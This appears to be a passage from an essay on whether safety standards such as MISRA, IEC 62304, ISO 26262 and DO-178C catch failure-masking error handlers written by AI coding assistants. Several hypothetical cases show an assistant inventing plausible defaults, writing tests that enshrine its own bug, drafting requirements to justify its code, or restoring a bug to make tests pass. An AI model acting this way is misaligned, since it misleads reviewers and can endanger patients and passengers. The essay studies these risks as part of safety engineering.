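The FDA created its category in response to a request from Tandem Diabetes Care about the t:slim X2, an insulin pump that can adjust insulin automatically using readings from a glucose sensor on the patient's body. According to Tandem's *Out of Range Alert on the t:slim X2 Insulin Pump*, automatic adjustment continues for up to 20 minutes after the pump and the sensor lose contact, and the pump then returns to the delivery settings stored in the patient's personal profile until readings resume.

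The older Cloudflare proxy also kept working without the data it needed, but its fallback fails every test.

| Test | Insulin pump without its sensor | Older proxy with an oversized file |
|---|---|---|
| Named trigger | No contact for 20 minutes | Cloudflare describes none |
| Justified substitute | Settings stored for that patient | A score of zero, which led websites to block real people |
| Signal | An alert that recurs until contact returns | No error |
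| Time limit | 20 minutes of automatic adjustment without contact | None |
| Forced test | The FDA's rule requires one | Cloudflare describes none |

The pump's stored settings have no time limit of their own, although they go out of date more slowly than a glucose reading, and Tandem tells patients to check their blood with a separate meter while the pump is using them. Patients can also change how long the pump waits before the alert, and someone who chooses a longer delay could be on the stored settings for a while before it appears.

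The proxy's result shows that nobody had established beforehand what a false zero would do. It is not evidence that crashing would have been better, since the version that crashed did more damage. Cloudflare's customers were fortunate that the number was used only to decide who could visit a website.

### Choosing a default without the hazard analysis

An AI assistant writes error handling from the code, the developer's request and any other documents it can access. If these don't include the hazard analysis, the assistant lacks the information it needs to judge whether a default is safe.

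Cloudflare's software and the infusion pump could use nearly identical code to reuse the last good value. This was the right repair for Cloudflare, because a slightly old list of traits still identifies most bots. In the pump it caused an overdose, because the controller needed an up-to-date flow reading.

Knowing the type of device may not be enough to choose a fallback either. ADCES (2026), an association of diabetes educators, compares how automated insulin systems respond to a lost sensor. Tandem's pumps return to programmed rates. The Omnipod 5 stops adjusting for glucose and delivers a rate that its algorithm determines. The twiist returns to programmed rates within 30 minutes, and the iLet prompts the user for information. A programmer who copied one product's fallback into another might choose a mode that the second product's designers never tested.

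The Ariane code shows how little of this reasoning may appear in a program. Its engineers had found seven variables whose conversion could raise an exception. They protected four and left three unprotected, because they wanted to limit the processor's workload and believed that those three would stay within range. The inquiry board found no reference to this justification in the source code. With only that code, neither an AI assistant nor a human programmer could have told whether the engineers had left the three unprotected on purpose, or known that the decision relied on assumptions that would fail on Ariane 5.

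General rules about error handling do not supply the missing information. Some safety standards call for defensive programming, meaning code that checks for bad data and tolerates it, and assistants do sometimes omit checks that a program needs. But suppose a developer tells an assistant only to avoid `unwrap`. The assistant could comply like this:

```rust
let features = load_features(file).unwrap_or_default();
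```

If loading fails, this line substitutes the default value for that type of data, such as an empty list or zero. The program no longer panics or reports the error. Cloudflare also requires services to check whether the systems they depend on are in an expected state, which might catch the problem.

If the assistant has the hazard analysis, it can implement the fallback specified there, including the alarm and time limit. Otherwise, it can pass the error up to the calling code and ask the developer what the machine should do next.

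## The case that existing standards already cover it

Companies that make infusion pumps, brakes and railway signals already work under standards for error handling, most of which predate AI assistants. On one view, assistants therefore create no new problem. A rule against ignoring errors applies no matter who or what wrote the code, so a company that follows the rules should catch failure-masking code from an assistant just as it would from a programmer.

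The standards come in two kinds. A *coding standard* sets rules for source code, many of which a static analyser can check without running the program. A *lifecycle standard* covers how a team specifies, builds and verifies the software.

MISRA, which publishes the best-known coding standards for safety-critical C and C++, had to decide how to treat machine-written code long before language models could write any. Engineers often draw a control system as a diagram, and a tool then translates the diagram into C. *Why Should Auto-Generated C be Treated any Differently from Hand-Coded C?* (2008) describes a common view, shared by MISRA's C guidelines, that this code should go through exactly the same checks as hand-written code. MISRA has relaxed some rules for generated code. For example, Jill Britton of the tool company Perforce says that rules about telling the letter l from the digit 1 do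 not matter in code that no human will read (Flaherty, 2025, *MISRA-C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C*). In general, though, MISRA (2025) holds that similar criteria can apply to both kinds of code, because a translation tool can also produce undesirable constructs.

Code from a language model gets no such relaxation, according to *How MISRA C 2025 Is Tackling AI & Rust Challenges* (Rozenau, 2025). Rozenau, who writes for the testing-tool vendor Parasoft, explains that a language model lacks the deterministic guarantees of a diagram translator, so its code needs static analysis, peer review and unit tests, as human-written code does. Parasoft's press release in DEVOPSdigest's *Parasoft Expedites Support for New MISRA C2025 Compliance Standard* gives the same account of the 2025 guidelines. Britton sounded less certain, telling Flaherty that AI-generated code worries people more than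 the older kind does and that they are still asking how to deal with it.

### Rules for error codes

Perforce's *What Developers Need to Know About MISRA C:2025* (2025) counts 225 active guidelines in the 2025 edition of MISRA C. Two of them deal directly with ignored return codes. SciTools' *MISRA C 2025* gives Directive 4.7 as "If a function returns error information, then that error information shall be tested". Rule 17.7 requires a program to use the value that a function returns. Both are "required" guidelines, so a project that breaks one has to record and justify the deviation. The unchecked `fseek` call that led to a read from the wrong place in a file breaks both.

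Rules 22.8 to 22.10 cover functions such as `strtod` that report errors through a separate variable. The program must clear that variable before the call and test it afterwards.

Other standards for C and C++ contain much the same rule. SEI's ERR33-C requires programs to detect and handle errors from the standard library, and its POS54-C does the same for a common set of operating-system functions. Gerard Holzmann's *The Power of Ten* (2006), ten rules he wrote at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, includes a rule to check every return value. Rule 115 of JSF AV C++ (2005), Lockheed Martin's standard for the F-35 fighter, is similar. Rule 208 of the same standard bans exceptions because Lockheed Martin did not consider the tools of the time good enough to support them. The ban makes broad catches impossible, but it also means programmers have to report every error in a way that C++ makes easy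 to ignore.

Analysers enforce these rules only in part. IAR, which makes tools for embedded software, splits Directive 4.7 into two checks. *MISRAC2012-Dir-4.7_a* warns if a program discards the result of `malloc`, which requests memory and can fail, but not if the program stores the result and does nothing more with it. *MISRAC2012-Dir-4.7_b* warns if the program overwrites the stored result without testing it. MathWorks' *MISRA C:2023 D4.7* checks calls to "sensitive standard functions", which would not include a pump maker's own `read_flow`.

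In a comparison of its C guidelines with MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses, MISRA (2025) rated its own coverage of unchecked return values (CWE-252) as "weak", one of 5 such ratings among 42 entries. It did so because the coverage relies on a *directive*. Unlike a MISRA *rule*, which an analyser can in principle check from the code alone, a directive may also require design documents or a person's judgement to check.

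MISRA (2021) accepts a claim of compliance as credible only when a team has developed the code under a process that meets MISRA's principles, so a clean report from an analyser is not enough. Somebody also has to enforce the rules. By Barr's account, Toyota sold a car whose watchdog code broke a MISRA rule.

### Rules for exceptions

MISRA's current C++ standard is MISRA C++:2023, which MISRA corrected in 2026. Camacho's *MISRA C++:2023 TC1:2026* (2026) says the corrections did not change the rule numbers, and Qt's *MISRA C++:2023 (TC1:2026) Supported From Day One* (2026) says they added no guidelines.

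SciTools' *MISRA C++ 2023* lists eight rules about exceptions. One of them, Rule 18.3.1, recommends a broad catch, meaning at least one handler for all exceptions that nothing else has handled. MathWorks' *MISRA C++:2023 Rule 18.3.1* explains that an unhandled exception can end the program abruptly, before it has cleaned up. It advises putting this last-resort handler in `main`, the function where a C++ program starts. MathWorks' *AUTOSAR C++14 Rule A15-3-3* covers an older car-industry standard that MISRA has merged into its own, which requires such a handler in `main` and in the main function of each task. The repaired infusion pump also needed such a handler.

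The topics of the other seven rules include how a handler should receive an exception and which functions must never raise one. None of the eight forbids a broad catch deeper in the program, and none requires a handler to do anything. MathWorks' example of code that complies with Rule 18.3.1 has three handlers, each containing only a placeholder comment. MathWorks presumably expects developers to fill them in, but the code complies with the rule even if they don't.

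Stricter rules exist elsewhere. AUTOSAR's Rule A15-3-4 allows catch-all handlers only in a few places, such as main functions and the boundaries between independent components. The analyser vendor SonarSource has a C++ rule against them, except in `main` and in handlers that rethrow an error.

SEI's rules for Java are the most direct about swallowed errors. ERR00-J forbids suppressing or ignoring checked exceptions, which Java's compiler forces programmers to deal with, and SEI counts printing an error message and carrying on as ignoring the exception. ERR08-J forbids catching null-pointer exceptions or any broader category that includes them, which rules out `catch (Exception e)`. Few pumps or brakes run Java, however, so these rules seldom apply to the most dangerous software.

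### Lists of weaknesses

MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a reference list. No regulator certifies products against it, but many analysers label their findings with its numbers. CWE-390 covers detecting an error and taking no action, and CWE-391 covers leaving an error condition unchecked. CWE-396 covers broad catch blocks, which MITRE says static analysis is highly effective at finding. CWE-755 is a wider class that includes CWE-396 and covers any bad handling of exceptional conditions.

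The remedies in GCVE's copy of *CWE-390 Detection of Error Condition Without Action* allow a program to keep running after an error. The program can fix the problem and try again, alert the user and continue, or alert the user and close.

OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks the security risks of web applications, added "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions" to its Top 10 for 2025. Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* (2025) describes the category as covering programs that fail to prevent, detect or respond well to unusual situations. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists 24 weaknesses under it, including all four above. The list also includes uncaught exceptions, so the category covers errors that crash a program as well as errors that a program hides.

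The table sets these rules against the five forms of masking.

| Form of masking | Rules and weakness entries against it | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Broad catch | AUTOSAR A15-3-4; SEI ERR08-J; JSF Rule 208 (bans all exceptions); CWE-396 | Any broad catch, under MISRA C++:2023 |
| Swallowed error | SEI ERR00-J; CWE-390; CWE-391 | A handler that substitutes a value |
| Ignored return code | MISRA C Directive 4.7 and Rule 17.7; MISRA C++ Rule 0.1.2; SEI ERR33-C; Power of Ten rule 7; JSF Rule 115; CWE-252 | A test of the code followed by a bad response |
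| Plausible default | No coding rule; CWE-392; CWE-755 | Nearly all cases |
| Silent fallback | No coding rule; CWE-392; CWE-755; CWE-636 if the fallback is less secure | Nearly all cases |

CWE-392, "Missing Report of Error Condition", fits the last two forms well. But it describes the mistake without giving an analyser a way to detect it, and MITRE's list for the OWASP category omits it.

Deleted checks are even harder for coding rules to catch. MISRA C's Directive 4.4 and MISRA C++'s Rule 5.7.2 advise against leaving commented-out code, so an analyser could flag the dose limit that somebody commented out. If an assistant deletes those lines instead, no coding rule applies to the remaining code.

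### Masking that passes the rules

The infusion pump's frozen reading can be rewritten in C++ that satisfies the rules above, apart from JSF's ban on exceptions:

```cpp
try {
    flow = sensor.read();
    last_flow = flow;
} catch (const SensorTimeout&) {
    flow = last_flow;
}
```

The handler catches only one named kind of error, so it is not a broad catch. It catches the error by reference, as Rule 18.3.2 requires, and it isn't empty. A C version that tested the sensor's error code and then copied `last_flow` would satisfy both Directive 4.7 and Rule 17.7. Directive 4.14 requires a validity check on data from outside the program, but 4.8 ml/h is a believable flow and would pass, so the pump would still overdose the patient when the sensor is disconnected.

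The safe version of the pump also catches `SensorTimeout`, but it sounds an alarm and starts the degraded mode. An analyser cannot determine which response is right without the hazard analysis.

Code can satisfy even rules intended to make programs more defensive without handling the unexpected case. MISRA C's Rule 16.4 requires every `switch` statement, which chooses between several cases, to have a default branch for values that match none of them. Rule 15.7 similarly requires a final `else` after an `if`...`else if` chain. A comment alone is enough to fill either branch.

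A coding rule can also make masking harder to see. Suppose a programmer writes `(void)sensor_read(&flow);`, which discards the error code on purpose. Rule 17.7 allows this but Directive 4.7 does not, and a reviewer can easily see that the error is ignored. An assistant asked to clear the Directive 4.7 warning might check the error code and reuse the last reading on failure. This removes the warning and looks like careful error handling. Rozenau describes a Parasoft product that works with GitHub Copilot to suggest fixes for MISRA violations, and he says developers still need to review them. For error handling, that review has to cover what the machine will do after the fix, because the warning will clear whether the response to the error is good or bad.

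Coding standards cover ignored return codes fairly well, as well as, in some languages, broad catches and swallowed errors. They barely address plausible defaults and silent fallbacks, which look most like proper error handling.

### Deciding the response in advance

Lifecycle standards can cover these cases because they require engineers to decide, before anyone writes the handler, how the software should respond to a failure.

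The main software standard for medical devices is IEC 62304, first published in 2006 and amended in 2015. It sorts software into three classes by the harm it could contribute to, and Class C covers death or serious injury. If the design of a Class C software unit includes fault handling, meaning how the unit defines, isolates and recovers from errors, the manufacturer must set acceptance criteria for it. The standard also requires manufacturers to analyse how software could contribute to a hazardous situation, and to trace each software measure that controls a risk through to its verification.

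An infusion pump could easily fall into Class C. If its acceptance criteria include "an alarm sounds within one second of losing the flow sensor", the frozen-reading version fails, but if nobody thought about a lost sensor, the handler may pass because no criterion covers that case. IEC 62304 has to leave the content of the criteria to the manufacturer because it also covers ventilators, pacemakers and X-ray machines.

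ISO 26262 is the equivalent standard for cars. Part 6 of the 2018 edition, which covers software, requires mechanisms for detecting and handling errors, which engineers choose based on a safety analysis. Its examples of detection include range checks, plausibility checks and watchdog monitoring. Its examples of handling include switching off a function to reach a safe state, and graceful degradation that prioritizes the most important functions. The standard's "warning and degradation strategy" specifies both how the car keeps working with reduced functions and how it alerts the driver, so a fallback with no alert leaves out part of what engineers are supposed to specify.

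IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, and much industrial and infrastructure equipment follows it or a standard derived from it. It grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4, the most demanding. Part 3 of the 2010 edition recommends defensive programming at level 2 and highly recommends it at levels 3 and 4, where a team that doesn't use it should explain why. Part 7 describes defensive programming as detecting abnormal control flow or data and reacting in an acceptable way that the designers determined beforehand. An assistant's extra handlers may look like defensive programming, but a default that the assistant made up while writing the function doesn't qualify, even if the value happens to be harmless, because the designers didn't determine it beforehand.

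These standards therefore prohibit most masking of errors that engineers have foreseen. They give less protection against a handler for an error that nobody considered, because there is no specified response to compare it with. The team can still catch such a handler by checking whether anyone asked for it.

### Code that no requirement asks for

Aviation has the clearest rules on this. Regulators in the United States and Europe accept DO-178C (2011) as guidance for certifying aircraft software. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Umer, 2025) explains that DO-178C requires a defined coding standard but does not prescribe a programming language. DO-178C also relies heavily on *traceability*. Engineers link each requirement for the aircraft system to more detailed software requirements, then to source code and tests. They must be able to follow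 these links in both directions, so a reviewer should be able to start from a piece of code and find the requirement it implements.

Code that no requirement calls for is *extraneous code*. *Dead code* is extraneous code that got in by mistake and can never run in any configuration of the aircraft. *Deactivated code*, such as a feature for another model of aircraft, has a requirement but is switched off on purpose.

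DO-178C's definition of dead code makes an exception for defensive programming structures that improve robustness. An error handler that an AI assistant adds unasked could be dead code or could fall under this exception. The team may have grounds to keep a handler that protects against a real hazard, but one that the assistant added by default is probably extraneous.

Car software has a traceability rule too, MISRA C's Directive 3.1, which requires all code to be traceable to documented requirements. SciTools lists it among the directives its analyser cannot check, as it depends on requirements kept in other documents.

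Traceability depends on people keeping accurate records, and a three-line handler is easy to miss. Aviation has a second check that can find it. Testers write their tests from the requirements, and a tool then measures *structural coverage*, which is how much of the code those tests ran. Code that isn't based on a requirement tends to show up as a gap. The required coverage depends on how badly a failure could affect the aircraft. DO-178C's Level C, for major failures, requires the tests to run every statement. Level B, for hazardous failures, also requires them to take every decision both ways. Level A, for catastrophic failures, also requires them to show that each condition within a decision independently affects the outcome.

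### Illustration: a handler that can never run

Suppose an aircraft program converts the reading from a wing-flap sensor into an angle. The requirement is to look up the angle in a calibration table with 16 entries, numbered 0 to 15. An assistant writes this function for a Level B system (the example is invented):

```c
int16_t flap_angle(uint16_t raw)
{
    int16_t angle;
    uint16_t index = raw >> 12;                   /* always 0 to 15 */
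    status_t status = table_read(index, &angle);  /* fails above 15 */

    if (status != STATUS_OK)
    {
        angle = 0;                                /* flaps retracted */
    }
    return angle;
}
```

The raw reading is a 16-bit number, from 0 to 65,535. Shifting it right by 12 bits divides it by 4,096 and drops the remainder, so the index can never be more than 15. `table_read` reports an error only for a higher index, so the handler can never run. But the assistant had a good reason to write the handler, because Directive 4.7 requires the program to test the error code.

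The testers check a reading for each of the 16 entries, plus the lowest and highest possible readings, and every test passes. The coverage tool then reports that the tests ran four of the function's five executable statements and took only one branch of the `if`. Level B requires all five statements and both branches, so the team has to explain the gap.

DO-178C lists the possible explanations for code that testing did not execute. The tests may be incomplete, a requirement may be missing, or the code may be extraneous or deactivated. More tests of the function won't execute the handler, because no reading produces an index of 16. Nobody deactivated the handler on purpose, and no requirement covers reporting the flaps as retracted.

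The team could remove the handler and read the table directly with `return angle_table[raw >> 12];`. This also complies with Directive 4.7, because it leaves no error code to test. The engineers would then assess the effect of the change and repeat any affected tests.

They could try to justify keeping the handler as a defence against a memory fault that corrupts the index between the shift and the lookup. This could persuade a reviewer that the `if` belongs there, but it is also a reason not to return zero. If the flaps are extended, a stall-warning system that receives "retracted" might calculate the wrong safe speed.

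Or they could write the missing requirement, for example "if the table lookup fails, the software shall mark the flap angle as invalid and alert the crew". DO-178C calls this a *derived* requirement because it specifies behaviour beyond the higher-level requirements, and the team must send it to the people who assess the safety of the whole aircraft. If they accept it, the team replaces the zero with an invalid marker. A tester can then swap `table_read` for a stand-in that always returns an error, check that the alert appears, and close the coverage gap.

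Programmers sometimes handle a case that should be impossible with an assertion, which stops the program if the case occurs. MISRA's 2026 corrections to its C++ standard explicitly allow this. Camacho gives the example `assert(false && "Unexpected case")`, which would previously have broken the rule against conditions that never change. An assertion at least makes the failure visible, unlike the zero. But C and C++ compilers can leave assertions out of a finished product, and stopping a flight computer may be unacceptable, so a team using them still needs to decide what the software should do if the case occurs in flight.

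### How far the coverage check reaches

Other industries are less strict about structural coverage. A medical device maker can comply with IEC 62304 without measuring it, although the maker may choose to or have to for another reason.

| Standard | If the tests cannot reach a handler |
|---|---|
| DO-178C (aircraft), Levels A to C | The team finds the reason, and removes the handler if it is extraneous |
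| ISO 26262-6 (cars) | The team adds tests or gives a rationale for the gap |
| IEC 61508-3 (industrial systems) | The team explains the gap; defensive code is the standard's own example of one |
| IEC 62304 (medical devices) | No coverage measurement is required, so the gap may go unnoticed |

The coverage check also works best on the least dangerous handlers, those that can never run and so can't hurt anyone unless a later change makes them reachable. The pump's handler for a lost sensor can run, and a single test that disconnects the sensor would execute every line of it, so the coverage tool would report no gap. A tester checking for the required alarm would notice that it didn't sound, but one checking only that the pump keeps running without the sensor would record a pass.

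Broad catches make coverage even less informative. If a handler catches every kind of error, a test that triggers one timeout is enough to cover it completely, even though the same lines also run after a null pointer or corrupted memory.

Traceability can miss a fallback because teams often trace whole functions to requirements without tracing the individual lines. `read_flow` would trace to "the software shall read the flow sensor once a second", and the same link would cover any fallback inside the function. A requirement can also be wrong. An outdated requirement called for the alignment routine that destroyed the first Ariane 5, so the routine was not extraneous code.

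A team can narrow the first gap without a new standard by tracing every error handler to its own requirement and treating any handler without one as unfinished. This rule would apply equally to handlers written by people and by assistants, as the defenders of existing standards want. The team would have to write many more requirements, and someone who knows the hazards would have to read each one.

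## The case that certification needs new evidence for AI-written code

Requiring a reason for every error handler works only if someone can supply the reasons and someone else has time to check them. Some safety engineers think AI assistants undermine both conditions, and that a company using one should have to produce evidence it would not need for code written by people.

In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) gives "no" as the quick answer to whether code from a language model can satisfy IEC 61508, ISO 26262 or DO-178C. The software part of IEC 61508 alone has more than 50 documentation requirements, and he expects nobody to accept a model's statement that it has met them. As far as he knew, none of these standards had provisions for such code.

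A company could still meet the requirements itself by having people check and document what the assistant wrote. Whether that works depends on some of the standards' assumptions about how people write software.

### What the standards assume

The standards assume that somebody had a reason for each piece of code. If a reviewer asks why a handler returns the last sensor reading, a programmer might answer that the hazard analysis allows it for two seconds, or admit that the code wouldn't compile without a handler. Either answer helps the reviewer. An AI assistant will also give a reason, but it may not be why the assistant wrote the handler that way. StarFish Medical, a medical device developer, has a rule that programmers should discard AI code they don't understand, even if it works. That rule isn't enough to prevent masked failures, because a programmer can understand what `flow = last_flow`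 does without knowing whether it is safe for the patient.

An assistant can also write a requirement to justify code that already exists. *AI-Based Tooling* (Charrier, 2026) describes working out the purpose of existing code and writing matching requirements as one valuable use of AI. This could help with an old program whose documents are missing, but it would defeat traceability if a team applied it to an assistant's own fallbacks. For example, an assistant could invent a handler that reuses the last reading, then write "if the flow sensor does not answer, the software shall use the last valid reading", and the handler would trace to a requirement. Aviation's safety review of derived requirements gives some protection against this.

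Reviewers also have to read code about as fast as others write it. Suppose a reviewer can check 150 lines of safety-critical code an hour, and an assistant produces 3,000 lines a day (both figures are invented). Each day's code then takes 20 hours to review. If the code has one error handler per 30 lines, someone also has to check 100 handlers a day against the hazard analysis. The team can slow the assistant down, hire more reviewers or review the code less carefully. Innolitics' *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026), an article from a medical software consultancy, uses the term "dark code" for code that no person has read.

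Finally, the standards rely on some independence between the people who write code and the people who test it. For the most critical aircraft software, DO-178C requires someone other than the developer to do much of the verification. Two engineers could meet this requirement and still use the same AI assistant, one to write a function and the other to write its tests.

### One mistake in both the code and the tests

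Suppose the infusion pump's requirements include "the pump shall continue to deliver if the flow sensor stops responding". The designers meant the fixed-rate mode with an alarm, as the hazard analysis describes, but the assistant has only the one sentence. It takes "continue" to mean carrying on as before, so it writes the faulty `read_flow` function, which returns the last reading. When an engineer asks for a test, the assistant writes this:

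```python
def test_pump_continues_without_sensor():
    sensor.set_reading(4.8)
    control_step()
    sensor.disconnect()
    control_step()
    assert read_flow() == 4.8
    assert motor.is_running()
```

The test creates the fault that leads to the overdose, and it passes. It leaves no coverage gap, and an engineer can trace the requirement to both the function and the test. The project's records look complete, but they all depend on one misreading of "continue".

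The test also makes the bug harder to remove, because it treats a frozen 4.8 as correct. If a programmer later fixes the bug, the test will fail, and an assistant told to make all the tests pass might put the bug back.

An assistant can also copy a mistake into the tests by reading the code and testing for whatever it does. A team can prevent this by giving the test writer the requirements and the hazard analysis but not the code. But a fresh session of the same model, given only the ambiguous sentence, could easily misread it in the same way. Another company's model might too, if its training data contained similar programs. A tester who knows infusion pumps would be more likely to ask what the nurse should see when the sensor fails.

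Human testers also misread requirements, sometimes in the same way as the programmer. The pump example shows how an error can spread from code to tests, but not how often this happens. Still, when the same assistant wrote the code and the tests, a passing test is weaker evidence than the standards assume.

### How tool qualification works

Safety standards already have rules for software used to produce other software. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a processor, could introduce a fault into a brake controller even if the controller's source code was correct. Tool qualification is the evidence that a team can trust a tool for a particular use. Part 8 of ISO 26262, the car standard, requires a risk assessment for tools, including compilers, code generators, and test and analysis tools. It does not require qualification for every tool, as itemis' *Tool Qualification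 (ISO 26262)* explains.

The assessment works like this:

1. The team describes how it will use the tool, including the tool's inputs and outputs.
2. It determines the *tool impact* (TI). The tool is TI1 if a malfunction could neither introduce a safety-related error into the product nor leave one undetected. Otherwise it is TI2.
3. It judges the *tool error detection* (TD), which is how likely the rest of the process is to prevent or catch the tool's mistakes. Siemens summarizes the grades as high confidence (TD1), medium confidence (TD2) and all other cases (TD3).
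4. It combines the two in a table to get a *tool confidence level* (TCL).
5. If the result is TCL2 or TCL3, the team must qualify the tool, as Analog Devices notes. TCL1 requires no qualification.

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

ISO 26262 lists four ways to qualify a tool. The team can rely on a good record of earlier use, evaluate how the maker developed the tool, validate the tool by testing it against its requirements, or use a tool whose maker followed a safety standard. ISO 26262 also grades car functions from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most demanding. For a TCL3 tool at ASIL C or D, it most strongly recommends the last two methods.

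The name "tool confidence level" is a little misleading. Siemens describes TCL1 as a high level of confidence, but for a TI2 tool that confidence comes from the checks around the tool. Validas, a company that qualifies tools, explains TCL1 as "don't trust the tool; check correctness of outputs".

### Classifying an assistant twice

Suppose a carmaker uses an AI assistant to write code that reads the brake pedal's position, an ASIL D function. The tool impact is TI2 regardless of how the team works, because a plausible default value written by the assistant could end up in the car's software.

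In one project, the team verifies all the code. An engineer compares each function with the hazard analysis. A tester who has not seen the code writes tests from the requirements, including some that disconnect the pedal sensor, and a static analyser checks that the code follows the coding rules. The team argues that these steps would very probably catch a faulty error handler.

In another project, the assistant writes the tests as well, and the team accepts any code that passes them. The tests may repeat a mistake the assistant made in the code, and nobody else looks for it.

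| | Team verifies everything | Team relies on the assistant's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tool impact | TI2 | TI2 |
| Tool error detection | TD1 | TD3 |
| Tool confidence level | TCL1 | TCL3 |
| Qualification | Not required | Mandatory |

The result changes from no qualification to the strictest kind, even if the assistant writes identical code in both projects.

Qualifying a general-purpose assistant at TCL3 would be very hard. An engineer validating a compiler can test it against the definition of the programming language and expect the same output from the same input. No comparable definition exists for "write suitable error handling". The assistant may also respond differently to the same request, and its vendor may replace the model. Charrier, of the embedded software company Wind River, says that probabilistic output does not really fit the predictability that qualification depends on.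 He thinks projects need a human in the loop until the qualification standard changes.

Most teams would therefore aim for TCL1, which makes the TD1 judgement crucial. ISO 26262 does not put a number on the "high" confidence that TD1 requires. A team could measure its checks by planting failure-masking handlers in the code without telling the reviewers and testers. If they caught all 60 of 60 planted handlers, they could still be missing about 5% of such handlers (the upper limit at 95% confidence). If the assistant wrote 200 masking handlers during the project, as many as 10 might then reach the car. A certifier could reasonably ask for a measurement like this, and for a new one whenever the model changes.

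### Tool classes for industrial and aircraft software

IEC 61508 classifies tools by what their output can affect. A T1 tool, such as a plain text editor, contributes nothing of its own to the finished program. A T2 tool tests or checks the program, so it can miss a fault but can't create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that contributes to the finished program.

An assistant that writes product code fits T3 even if engineers check every line, because the class doesn't depend on later checks. The team needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation. Without that evidence, the team needs effective measures to control any faults the tool introduces. For a language model, controlling faults is the realistic option, and much of that work would be checking the output.

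For aircraft, DO-178C relies on a companion document, DO-330. Validas' *What Is Tool Classification?* lists five tool qualification levels in DO-330, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. A tool needs qualification only if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. The level depends on what the tool does and how critical the software is.

| Software level | Tool writes flight code | Tool checks code, and the team skips other work as a result | Tool only checks code |
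|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The flap-angle function in the earlier example was Level B, so an assistant whose code went into the aircraft unverified would need TQL-2 qualification. TQL-2 requires detailed evidence of how the tool's maker specified, built and tested it, and the vendor of a general-purpose assistant is unlikely to have that evidence.

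### The reply: verify the output

Defenders of the existing standards can accept all of this and still see no need for new evidence, because the tool rules already let teams either qualify the assistant or check what it writes. *AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026), a paper on AI in systems engineering, points out that safety-critical industries already let engineers use tools whose inner workings nobody has certified, as long as qualified people verify the outputs within an approved process.

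Innolitics argues that no code is compliant in itself, even code typed by hand. Compliance depends on the evidence around the code, such as requirements, risk controls and test results, which a company can produce whoever or whatever wrote the program. Innolitics compares doubts about AI-written code with earlier doubts about agile development, in which teams work in short cycles. It says the medical device industry believed for two decades that the FDA would accept only projects that finished each stage before starting the next. The FDA later cleared devices whose makers openly described working in short cycles, because they still produced the required evidence.

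Human programmers are unpredictable too, and no standard requires a company to qualify them the way it would a compiler. They also don't always record the reasons for their decisions, as the standards assume they do. *AI as Consumer and Participant* describes a persistent weakness in safety engineering, where teams reconstruct the reasons for a design when certification approaches instead of recording them when they make the decision. The Ariane engineers left three variables unprotected without giving the reason in the source code. The paper proposes that a named person should take responsibility for every statement in a project's records, including those an AI drafts. A team that did this for its error handlers might have better evidence than many teams of human programmers have now.

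This is a strong answer to the claim that nobody can certify AI-written code, but it is less convincing about masked failures, as an invented case in the Innolitics article illustrates. Cardiologists have used a language model to write a program that looks for early signs of heart failure in heart recordings. Engineers leave the program as it is and build a wrapper that rejects bad input, catches any exception the program raises and checks that the output is within expected bounds. But if a handler inside the program swallows an exception and returns the previous patient's result, no exception reaches the wrapper, and the result is within bounds.

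Innolitics also requires code review and tests of failure modes, and its rules for AI-written code forbid exception handling that "swallows context". Those measures could catch the handler only if reviewers examine the program's code and the tests don't contain the same mistake. The main remaining dispute is whether a company should have to show how well its checks find masked failures, or only that it carried them out.

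### Automating the checks

Validas notes that TCL1 can cost more than qualifying the tool when detecting errors depends on manual code review. Slotosch, a co-founder of Validas, proposes automating most of the work in *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (2025), a paper for the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium 2026. The paper describes a set of tools for developing car software under ISO 26262, in which AI designs the architecture, writes the code and tests, and helps to automate reviews. The team classifies every AI tool and checks the output with traditional measures such as static analysis and code coverage, so that people need to step in only a few times. Slotosch calls the concept primarily theoretical and says it lacks practical implementation experience.

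In such a process, the pump's frozen-reading handler can get past static analysis, and the assistant's own test would cover it completely, so only the AI reviewer and the few human steps could catch it. Validas advises that verification tools typically need TCL3, because their errors can hide real defects. That advice would apply to an AI reviewer if no later step could catch a handler it had wrongly approved. The human steps would probably help most at the start, with engineers deciding what the machine must do after each failure and writing down the result a test should expect.

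*Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026), a paper for the SAE World Congress, examines uses of language models throughout the engineering of safety-critical systems. It classifies each use by the model's autonomy, its impact and how observable its output is. These categories distinguish more directly than ISO 26262 between a one-line suggestion that a programmer reads immediately and an agent that rewrites forty files overnight. ISO 26262 would put both in the same impact class, TI2.

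Thomas and Wagner conclude that language models can bring substantial benefits but are a significant source of development risk without appropriate safeguards. Slotosch also wants safeguards, but Thomas and Wagner pay more attention to the people involved, who may rely on a model too much or reject it without good reason. Over-reliance could lower a tool's error detection without anyone noticing. A reviewer who has approved 500 good handlers may barely read the next one, while the project's records still list the assistant as TD1.

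### Regulators and standards bodies in late 2026

Most official work on AI and safety deals with AI inside a product, such as a neural network that recognises pedestrians, and much less deals with AI that writes ordinary code for a product.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have come closest. Their technical report ISO/IEC (2024) TR 5469 covers the use of AI to design and develop safety-related functions. Validas explains that the report treats AI that only assists engineers as less critical than AI that makes automated decisions during development and so influences code or tests that enter the product. A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. According to BSI, the British standards body, it will also cover the use of AI to verify safety functions. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a June workshop on Linux in safety-critical systems, describes the draft's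 appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. That appendix could eventually provide the guidance Charrier is waiting for.

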